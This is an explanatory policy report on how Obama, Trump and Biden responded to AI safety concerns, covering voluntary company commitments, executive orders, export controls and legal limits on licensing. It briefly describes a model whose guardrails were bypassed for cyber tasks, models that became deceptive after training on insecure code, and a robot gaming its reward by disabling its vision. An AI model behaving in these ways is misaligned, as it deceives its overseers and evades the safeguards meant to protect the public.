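# How US presidents and other heads of government have responded to concerns about AI safeguards

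## What are AI safeguards, and what can a president do about them?

AI safeguards are measures meant to stop an artificial intelligence model from causing harm. Since 2016 three US presidents, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden, have had to say whether advanced AI could do serious damage and what the government would do about it. Their responses have ranged from remarks in interviews to export controls on a commercial product. Leaders in other countries have faced the same questions under different laws.

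Most of the argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about virology. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may now be unremarkable, and no single legal test for frontier models has become standard. Some rules identify them by the amount of computing used in training. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 instead relies on a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities.

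Training an AI model produces a set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them, which makes the model "open-weight". Published weights cannot be recalled, because anyone can copy them.

### Safeguards in the model, the company and the law

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters that screen what users type and what the model produces. These safeguards sometimes fail. In 2026 Amazon researchers reportedly got Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to perform cybersecurity tasks that its guardrails should have blocked, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals.

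Training also shapes a model's alignment, or whether it pursues what its developers and users intend. A model can become misaligned by accident. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the US could restrict dangerous models, cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write insecure code. Some of the models then became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code.

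A company's own safeguards around a model include testing it before public release, limiting who gets access, and protecting its weights from theft. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy on which risks they consider severe and how they will respond. Mark and Scher regard these policies as incomplete but usable templates for regulation.

Government safeguards could go as far as licensing, which would bar companies from releasing a model without permission. Other industries already have similar rules: aircraft designs need certification, drugs go through staged trials before the regulator reviews them, and nuclear plants need permission for both construction and operation. No US statute sets such a requirement for frontier models. The US has a voluntary arrangement instead, in which a Commerce Department office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has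 tested models since 2024 under agreements with their developers.

### The concerns put to leaders

One concern is misuse, in which someone uses a model to break into computer networks or to get help making a biological or chemical weapon. The danger comes from the user, and refusals, filters and limits on access all help reduce it.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without a malicious user. The worry is that a capable but misaligned model, with access to computers and some freedom to act, could work around the people supervising it. The relevant safeguards are tests of the model's behaviour and a reliable way to shut it down. A filter that blocks questions about weapons does little against this risk.

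The third concern is wider harm, such as job losses and biased decisions about loans or hiring, which can result from ordinary, lawful use of a model that works as its maker intended. Leaders often raise all three concerns in one speech, but a given measure may address only some of them. The June 2026 order, for example, sorts models by cyber capability alone.

### What each instrument can compel

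Public statements don't force anyone to act, but a company that needs the government's goodwill may act on them anyway. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. It restricted the release under pressure from the Trump administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

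A president can also ask company heads to make voluntary commitments. These carry no legal penalty of their own, but companies still have reasons to agree. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, points out that participating firms help write the terms, and that agreeing to a voluntary scheme is the best argument against a compulsory one. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* is more critical, arguing that the leading firms get government protection for their market position while smaller rivals struggle to catch up.

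An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. A president can use one to direct officials to start testing models, writing standards or changing what departments buy at once. Richards (2021) explained to Congress in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. A president also cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. An order telling the Commerce Department to test models that companies volunteer is therefore fairly safe legally, but one telling a private company when it may release a product needs a statute to authorize it.

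Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on their most powerful models. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three surviving parts of the 1950 act. Title I allows the president to make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains general provisions, including the power to collect information from industry. Congress let harsher powers, such as requisitioning property and setting prices, expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

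It is uncertain how far the act extends beyond reporting. Mark and Scher think that, on a generous reading, a president might use it to make cloud companies serve government-vetted customers first. But the act is meant to secure supplies, and they see no good way to use it to block a model's release. Advanced chips might count as a scarce material, but model weights do not, because anyone can copy them at no cost.

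The act is also close to expiring. Most of its powers lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since renewed them for short periods. The stopgap spending bill that Trump signed on 2 September moved the end date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). A House bill would extend the act to 2031 but confine Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. It cleared committee 41–0 in April but had no Senate companion bill by mid-August.

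Export controls are federal rules that require a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad or to foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Violations carry civil and criminal penalties. The Commerce Department has applied these controls to encryption software for decades. On paper, they do not restrict American customers. But when the department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, the company could not verify users' nationality in real time and switched the models off for everyone. The Atlantic Council considers export controls a poor fit for this purpose because, when applied to AI, they normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, while this order suspended a whole service.

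Federal purchasing works more slowly and reaches further than it first appears. An agency can require bidders to participate in government testing, or it can score participants higher. Tillipman thinks the scoring advantage is often more effective early on, because it changes companies' behaviour before anyone has announced a requirement. A contractor that builds a product on another company's model may also have to demand the same terms from the model's developer. Purchasing terms only have this influence if a company in the supply chain wants federal money.

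Agencies can also enforce existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that misdescribes its safety measures may face action from the commission. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate AI in medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration can regulate it in aircraft. These powers cover particular uses of AI or a company's conduct. Mark and Scher find no agency with authority over the development and release of frontier models themselves, and the institute that houses CAISI sets standards but cannot enforce them.

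### Why a licensing system would need Congress

The leading case on presidential overreach arose in 1952, when President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Under that test, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the action goes against what Congress wants.

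A general licensing system for AI models that a president imposed by executive order alone would, at best, fall in that uncertain middle category. Just Security predicts that courts would immediately block such a system if it lacked even an arguable basis in statute. The June 2026 order cites no statute and expressly disclaims mandatory licensing.

Using old statutes to regulate AI has also become harder. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would count as a major question, because private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024 alone. They concede that emergency powers might cover a true emergency, and that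 the courts never tested Biden's use of the Defense Production Act because nobody challenged it before Trump revoked the 2023 order.

Even Congress would have to draft legislation carefully, because the First Amendment protects speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing law regardless. Mark and Scher would include clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a requirement that the government justify refusing a license. They expect judges to take the spread of biological weapons more seriously than loss of control over AI, which some courts may find too abstract. Open-weight models are an especially hard case. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent rulings leave the federal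 government little room to regulate them.

An order's other weakness is that a later president can generally revoke it with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's on 20 January 2025. Purchasing rules can last longer. The federal security programme for cloud services began as guidance from the White House budget office, became in practice a requirement for selling to the government, and was later written into law.

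### Holding a model back for 30 days

Suppose a company plans to release a new model next week. Government testers believe the model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations, and the president wants utilities to have 30 days to fix them first.

A phone call to the developer could secure the full 30-day delay by that evening, or no delay at all. A meeting with several companies might work better, because a developer is more willing to wait if its rivals promise to wait too. The president could use an executive order to send federal cyber specialists to the utilities and keep the model off government systems, but not to change the release date. Under the Defense Production Act, officials could demand the company's test results and perhaps require it to prioritize a federal contract for repair work, but the company would still choose the release date.

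An export control could take effect that day. It would keep the model from foreign nationals, and therefore from everyone if the company could not tell which users were foreign nationals. A company that sold only to verified Americans could comply and still release on schedule. The threat of losing federal contracts might persuade a company that has many of them. Enforcement and new regulations would mostly come too late. White House review of a regulation can take up to 90 days, and public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, although emergency rules can skip the comment period.

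So no single instrument clearly gives the president legal authority to delay a release to the American public for 30 days. A request backed by the threat of export controls might secure that delay anyway, and critics with different politics say the administration has built a licensing system this way. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes that case from the left. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) considers the result worse than formal licensing because a company has no clear decision to dispute. The administration's argument is that officials facing a dangerous release next week cannot wait for Congress.

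A month is also short compared with the time it takes for similar models to become freely available. Leading open-weight models trail the frontier by only four to seven months, according to a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that Lawfare describes. After their 30 days, the utilities would have perhaps half a year before anyone could download models with similar skills. Some of those models would come from Chinese developers, whom a US president cannot order to wait.

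## What did Obama and the first Trump administration say about AI risk?

In 2016 an AI system usually did one job, such as labelling photographs or playing the board game Go, and nobody sold anything like today's frontier models. The White House had to decide how seriously to take predictions that machines would one day match people at every kind of task. Barack Obama responded mainly in a magazine interview and two reports that October, and Donald Trump responded during his first term with two executive orders and a memo to regulators.

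### Obama's interview with Wired

In August 2016, Obama spent more than an hour talking about AI with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, and Scott Dadich, editor-in-chief of Wired, according to Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*. MIT News reported that Wired published the conversation on 12 October in an issue Obama guest-edited.

Obama distinguished specialised AI, which handles particular tasks, from general AI, which would think as broadly as a person. *Artificial Intelligence needs to embed human values and relationships* (Madanapalle, 2016) gave self-driving cars, chatbots and search engines as examples of specialised AI. Obama thought general AI was worth discussing because it "stretches our imaginations" (ETCentric, *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*). But the downsides he listed were fewer jobs, more inequality and lower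 wages, all of which specialised AI could cause by itself.

Dadich raised the warnings of Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who feared that AI could outpace human understanding. Obama responded by describing two nearer dangers. He said that if a computer could play Go, an algorithm to maximise profits on the New York Stock Exchange was probably within sight, and whoever had it first could bring down the market. Someone might also give a self-teaching program the single job of penetrating the nuclear codes and launching missiles. He told his national security team not to "worry as much yet about machines taking over the world" but to worry about hostile states and groups breaking into systems. He saw this as similar to existing cybersecurity work, but against better-equipped attackers.

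Both examples are cases of misuse, because a person chooses the goal. Obama responded to the risk of losing control of AI with a joke. Ito said that a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years, but he thought it would take a dozen or two separate breakthroughs, which people could watch for. Obama replied, laughing, that somebody should stay close to the power cord and yank it out when they saw it about to happen. This would work only if people recognised the moment and the system were in one place. The second condition no longer holds once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, because nobody can unplug every copy.

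When Dadich also asked about an arms race, Obama said international norms and ways to verify compliance were in their infancy. He suggested that the United States, which other countries saw as the leading cyber power, should offer to restrain itself if they did the same. He doubted that Russia, China and Iran shared American values but wanted to raise the issue internationally anyway.

### The reports of October 2016

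Obama's advisers gave their reasons for patience in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies. The council expected general AI to be at least decades away, and the report's cover letter called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. The council acknowledged how uncertain such forecasts were. Expert guesses ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and in one survey half of AI researchers gave human-level AI at least even odds of arriving by 2040.

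The council also described the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until people can no longer understand or control the result. It thought such an explosion far from certain. It concluded that long-term fears "should have little impact on current policy", partly because it believed the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The government should tackle the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and pay for research on the later ones.

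That is a good argument for research and better security, which help whether or not powerful general systems are coming. It is a weaker argument for measures that make sense only if such systems are coming, such as requiring developers to report large training runs. Those measures take time to set up, so a government that waits for certainty may start too late.

As a partial answer, the council wanted a subcommittee to track progress at home and abroad. It also wanted companies to tell officials when they expected to reach a milestone soon, but did not propose legally requiring them to do so. The subcommittee's charter ran only to 31 July 2017, according to slides from the federal standards institute on the website of the HPC User Forum. One milestone researchers suggested was transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to others. For example, a model trained to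 translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian. Large language models now do all of this routinely.

The council was firmer about the systems of its own day. It wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" without justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. It took its examples from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at a White House workshop and later became chief executive of Anthropic. The paper describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the faster way to clean, or try a wet mop in an electrical outlet. If its designers reward it for finding no mess, it might disable its own vision to earn the reward without cleaning, which is a small failure of alignment. The council proposed extensive testing, methods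 borrowed from aircraft and power-plant engineering, and ethics teaching for students.

It paid as much attention to fairness. The news organisation ProPublica had found evidence of racial bias in a commercial tool that some judges used to score defendants' risk. The council recommended that federal agencies take extra care over the accuracy and fairness of AI used in important decisions about individuals. The council was fairly optimistic about defending against hacking. The Pentagon's research agency had just run a contest in which programs found and patched software flaws without human help. The council hoped such tools would make strong security much cheaper, though it expected attackers to use AI too.

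The council advised officials to check whether the existing rules for a product, such as a car or an aircraft, dealt with the risk before writing new ones. The general view among the 161 responses to a White House public consultation was that broad regulation of AI would be unwise for the time being. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) drew the same message from the reports.

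Drone regulation shows how this was meant to work. A federal rule that took effect in August 2016 allowed non-recreational flights of drones under 55 pounds, but only by day, no higher than 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and never over people. The transport department planned to relax those limits as evidence grew that drones could be flown safely. This method depends on regulators learning from small early failures, which happen with drones but might not happen with a runaway general AI.

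*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the companion research plan from the National Science and Technology Council, dealt with loss of control more directly. It made safety and security one of seven priorities for federally funded research. It named "goal misspecification", in which the goals programmers give a system do not match what they meant. It also called for systems that can explain their results, and for better ways to check that a system meets its specification and its users' needs.

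One paragraph looked further ahead, to software that substantially rewrites itself. The council wanted research on four safeguards for it:

- monitors that check whether the system still behaves as its designers intended
- confinement, so that nobody releases the system by mistake during evaluation
- methods for inferring what users value
- value frameworks that provably survive the system's changes to itself

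Safety researchers would recognise that list today, but it came without a budget. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research across all topics in 2015.

In a separate report on jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, the White House called for "aggressive policy action" to help Americans whom automation would leave worse off. The report appeared on 20 December 2016, a month before Obama left office.

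### Trump's first-term orders and guidance

Trump signed his first AI order on 11 February 2019, two years into his term. In Executive Order 13859, the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he told research agencies to make AI a priority in their budgets but set no amount. He also told agencies to open more federal data to researchers and to favour AI projects when allocating time on government supercomputers. He gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to plan the government's part in writing technical standards, and the budget office the same time to write guidance for regulators.

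In the order, Trump called for protecting privacy and civil liberties, making AI systems less vulnerable to malicious attack, and stopping "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" from acquiring American AI technology. He ordered a separate action plan for the last of these goals and allowed officials to classify the plan. He did not mention general AI, loss of control or discrimination. He called for training workers but said nothing about those who might lose their jobs.

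The standards institute published its plan on 9 August 2019, just inside the deadline. The budget office took 21 months to issue its *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, which came out on 17 November 2020. In it, the office's director, Vought (2020), told agencies to avoid any action that would "needlessly hamper" AI innovation and growth, and warned them against holding AI to an "impossibly high standard". He also suggested that they might use their powers against burdensome and inconsistent state laws.

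Under the guidance, an agency that wants to regulate first has to identify the problem and ask whether existing law or private action already deals with it. It then estimates costs and benefits, in money where possible, and compares the AI system with whatever it would replace. A program that reads X-rays might therefore be acceptable even if it makes mistakes, as long as radiologists make more. If the agency decides a rule isn't justified, it can still issue advice, run a pilot program, waive existing rules for an experiment or rely on voluntary standards.

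The comparison with existing practice is useful because banning a flawed system can leave people with a worse one. The word "needlessly" also left room for regulation, and Vought accepted that narrow, evidence-based rules could help American companies compete. But this kind of analysis works well for harms that officials can count, such as road accidents, and badly for unprecedented ones. Vought did remind agencies that some risk comes from "what is currently unknown", but offered no way to weigh it. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the document reasoned and nuanced, but raised concerns about its long-term effect on regulation.

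Vought listed more risks than Trump had, including discrimination, malicious use and threats to national security. In an appendix, he warned that an AI system's pursuit of its goals might diverge from what people originally intended, a concern similar to "goal misspecification" in Obama's research plan. For high-risk uses, he told agencies to consider back-up systems and ways to limit what a system can do when it fails.

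But the guidance focused on "narrow" AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. Vought's January 2020 draft had explicitly excluded "strong" or "general" AI, which it called theoretical and defined to include AI that could work across many fields at a human level or improve its own abilities. The final version dropped the sentence excluding it but kept the focus on narrow AI. In June 2020, between the draft and the final version, OpenAI released GPT-3, a single model that could translate, answer questions and write simple code without separate training for each.

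Agencies had until 17 May 2021, almost four months after Trump left office, to submit plans for following the guidance. In *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*, the law firm Wiley called the approach "relatively light touch" and noted that a new administration would be responsible for the planning.

Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed on 3 December 2020, covered the government's own use of AI, which Vought's memo had not. It set nine principles for civilian agencies, including that their AI should be lawful, accurate, secure and understandable. Agencies had to list their uses of AI, then either bring each one into line with the order or retire it. They also had to keep a way to switch off any application that departed from its intended use. Of these first-term measures, this requirement came closest to a safeguard against loss of control. The order exempted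 defence and national security systems, research, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors, and it put no duties on private developers.

### How different were they?

The documents from Trump's first term mostly don't support the common view that he and Obama were opposites on AI. His administration's 2019 update of the research plan kept all seven of the 2016 priorities, including safety, and added an eighth on partnerships with the private sector, according to Healthcare IT News' *White House emphasizes AI in updated R & D strategy*. On its page for the update, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), the federal computing-research programme NITRD ties the plan to the initiative that Trump launched with Executive Order 13859.

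Standards policy also changed little between the two administrations. Obama's council and Vought both wanted voluntary standards that industry helps to write, and both cited the same 1990s statute and the same budget-office circular. On regulation, both told officials to look first at existing rules and to consider the risks that AI removes as well as those it adds. Vought also referred agencies to a 2010 memo on scientific integrity by John Holdren, the Obama adviser who co-signed the cover letter to the 2016 report.

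The clearest change was the emphasis on national leadership. Obama's research plan also called for the United States to remain a world leader in AI, but as one of several reasons to fund long-term research. Trump put leadership in the title of his order and made it the overriding aim. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued by the White House in his second term, opens with the same theme. The two administrations also described other countries somewhat differently. Obama's council wrote mostly about research partners, though it also wanted to monitor foreign progress. Trump's order included allies too, but added a concern about adversaries who might take American technology.

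The burden of proof also shifted toward those who wanted new rules. Obama's council asked officials to look for cheaper ways of regulating that did not reduce safety. Vought told them to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and to consider forgoing regulation where a uniform national standard was not essential.

Both administrations left general AI out of regulation. Obama's advisers published their forecast and their reasoning, so later officials could check both against events, but Vought did not explain in his final guidance why it covered only narrow AI.

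## How did Biden respond to the first warnings about frontier models?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people were soon using a general-purpose AI model. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. President Joe Biden instead asked the companies for safety promises, announced the first set in July 2023, and signed an executive order on AI in October.

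### What Biden said

When a reporter asked on 4 April 2023 whether AI was dangerous, Biden replied, "It remains to be seen. It could be" (Biden, 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*). He had just told his science advisers that technology companies should make sure their products were safe before releasing them. He cited social media's effect on young people's mental health as an example of what happens when they don't. He wanted Congress to limit the collection of personal data, ban advertising targeted at children, and require companies to put health and safety first. The limits on data collection and advertising would do little about a model that could help someone build a weapon.

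This emphasis on privacy and fairness began before ChatGPT. The White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and in February 2023 Biden told agencies to protect people from algorithms that discriminate.

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google at the White House. Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger" and that he hoped they could "educate us" on how to protect society, according to the Associated Press. The White House (2023) wrote that the meeting covered openness about AI systems, ways to test them, and security against attackers. The companies' promises that July addressed all three subjects.

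Biden came closest to discussing loss of control on 1 June, in his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* (Biden, 2023). He said he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office and that "some are very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning." He added that there was "a lot to deal with", but changed the subject without saying whether he agreed or what he would do about it.

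At a meeting with AI experts in San Francisco on 20 June, Biden returned to the subjects of disinformation and job losses, the Los Angeles Times reported in *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023). By then, senior officials were meeting two or three times a week to work on AI policy, according to Fortune (2023).

Biden's later warnings were broader. At the United Nations in September 2024, he named "novel pathogens" and bioweapons among AI's "profound risks", according to a transcript published by the American Presidency Project. He also worried that dictators would use AI to tighten their control. He admitted that nobody had all the answers and said there might be no greater test of leadership than how governments dealt with AI.

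Biden (2025) called AI perhaps the most consequential technology of all time in his farewell address of 15 January 2025, *‘I Want to Warn the Country’*. He said that without safeguards it could threaten Americans' rights, privacy, work and national security, but insisted that America, not China, had to lead in developing it. He also warned of a "tech-industrial complex", borrowing from President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the arms industry. Eighteen months earlier, his first safeguards for frontier models had relied on voluntary compliance by some of the largest technology companies.

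### What the companies promised

Biden announced the 2023 commitments on 21 July in a speech of about six minutes. He called them "real" and "concrete", but also said that managing the risks would take new laws, regulations and oversight, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is short and contains eight promises:

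1. **Testing.** Companies will have their own staff and outside experts "red-team" major new models, which means attacking them to find flaws. Testers should look at whether a model helps people make biological, chemical or radiological weapons or break into computers, whether it can control physical equipment or copy itself, and whether it is biased.
2. **Sharing information.** Companies will work towards telling each other and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They will set up or join a forum for agreeing on safety standards.
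3. **Protecting model weights.** Companies will store unreleased weights securely, give access only to staff who need it, and run a programme to detect insider threats.
4. **Reporting flaws.** Companies will offer outsiders bounties or prizes for finding weaknesses, or add AI to the bug bounty schemes they already run.
5. **Marking AI-generated content.** Companies will develop watermarks or records of origin for audio and images, and tools for checking whether their system made a particular item.
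6. **Public reports.** For each significant new model, companies will publish its capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety test results.
7. **Research on social risks.** Companies will study bias, discrimination and privacy, protect children, and empower their trust and safety teams.
8. **Useful applications.** Companies will support AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, train workers and students, and help the public understand the technology.

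The test for self-copying deals with loss of control more directly than anything Biden said in public that year. The eighth promise is not a safeguard, and some of the others are narrower than they sound. The fifth leaves out text, which was what ChatGPT produced. The third covers only weights that a company wants to keep private, so Meta could sign and keep publishing the weights of its Llama models.

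Seven companies signed the voluntary commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight that joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the 16th signatory in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI, which later became a major developer, is not among them. The White House had consulted 20 other governments on the text.

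In the July version, promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company that stayed behind the leaders might therefore never have had a model covered. For the September group, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

Some of the promises called for outside scrutiny but did not say who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement.

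### Did the companies keep their promises?

The most detailed check came two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. Two of the four researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the full team settled the rest.

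A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described; leaks and press reports did not count.

The average score was 53%. (Other versions of the paper give 52% or 54%.) OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each promise were very uneven:

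| Promise | Average score | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they tested for every listed risk |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Only Anthropic clearly described an insider-threat programme |
| Reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
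| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Companies that made no audio or visual models passed automatically |
| Public reports | 64% | All 16 described their models' capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on social risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams |
| Useful applications | 35% | No company got the point for helping the public understand AI |

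Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, whichever of the paper's two figures is used. The figures differ because the paper scores Palantir inconsistently. Its summary lists Palantir among 11 companies with zero, but its detailed results give Palantir full marks, which adds three points out of a possible 48.

Wang and colleagues caution that a zero means they found no adequate public evidence, which is weaker than proof of a broken promise. Apart from promising public reports, the companies never agreed to publish evidence of what they were doing. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing, because describing its defences could help a thief. Some promises also made little sense for some signatories, such as protecting weights at companies that mostly don't develop models. Others were so vague that the researchers had to decide for themselves what counted. Meta, for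 example, got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

High scores can also mislead, because a yes-or-no score can record that a company tests its models but not how well it tests them. OpenAI got full marks for testing. But it had rushed internal testing of its GPT-4o model through in a single week, according to a Washington Post article cited in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

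Transformer's review, a year after the July announcement, found gaps of this kind. OpenAI's bug bounty left out problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran schemes that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, said the promise was so loosely worded that such schemes arguably complied with it. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments list that risk. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a step towards self-copying.

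MIT Technology Review gave a somewhat more favorable assessment at the same anniversary. It asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. It found more red-teaming and watermarking but could not tell how much of this the commitments had caused, according to a summary in the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*

### Do promises without penalties change anything?

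The case against voluntary commitments is that a company can sign them, get good publicity and change nothing. Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can make such a company appear to be acting.

Their results give this view some support. Every company described what its models could do, which the researchers attribute to market forces, since capabilities help sell a product. Scores were much lower for bug bounties and protecting model weights, which cost money and bring in few customers. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group averaged 45%, although both had at least 15 months to act. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' businesses already fitted the promises better. If so, part of the difference reflects who signed first. The study also cannot show what any company would have done without signing.

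Defenders reply that the commitments were meant to come before rules, and that they came quickly. The White House had them 11 weeks after the May meeting, far faster than Congress could have passed a law. The document describes them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they were valuable but had to lead to regulation. The law firm DWT, in its *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), expected them to offer some accountability in the meantime and perhaps a framework for later government action.

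Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on their most powerful models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, which is why they scored points for sharing information with the government. In 2024 the White House obtained separate promises on sexual images made or shared without consent. This time it gave companies such as Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their products, one of the changes Wang and colleagues recommend.

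So the reply is a fairly strong account of where later policy came from, but a weaker one of how companies behave when no rule follows. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published expert assessments of eight leading developers, and Cumming (2025) announced the conclusion in the title *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The institute's next assessment, in July 2026, found that companies were retreating from safety pledges as their models improved, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and the worst results were for "existential safety", which includes plans for loss of control. But the institute has campaigned for tighter control of AI since its 2023 letter, and the grades covered more than the companies' promises to Biden. Four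 of the nine companies also did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information about them.

Wang and colleagues would keep voluntary commitments, but want each one to specify what evidence would show that a company had kept it and to apply only to companies for which it makes sense. They also want companies to publish a progress report, for example six months after signing. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Transformer that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely and that outside assessments would eventually need "teeth".

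When Trump revoked the executive order that followed the 2023 commitments, he left the commitments in place, and his own 2026 accord also relies on signed company promises. The companies said in 2023 that they intended to keep their commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and Congress has not passed a law that does so for frontier models.

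## What did Biden's 2023 executive order require, and what came of it?

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their voluntary commitments. The order made part of those commitments a legal duty by requiring developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results.

Those duties take up about a page of the order, which runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) also covers discrimination, workers' rights, privacy, competition, immigration and the government's own use of AI. In it, Biden wrote that AI held "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". At the signing he called the order the most significant step any government had taken on AI safety, but said Congress still had to act. He also talked at some length about deepfakes,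 having watched a fake video of himself. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had added to Biden's worries about AI.

### Which models the order covered

The reporting duties applied to what Biden called "dual-use foundation models". These were models trained on broad data that had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked in many contexts. To qualify, a model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

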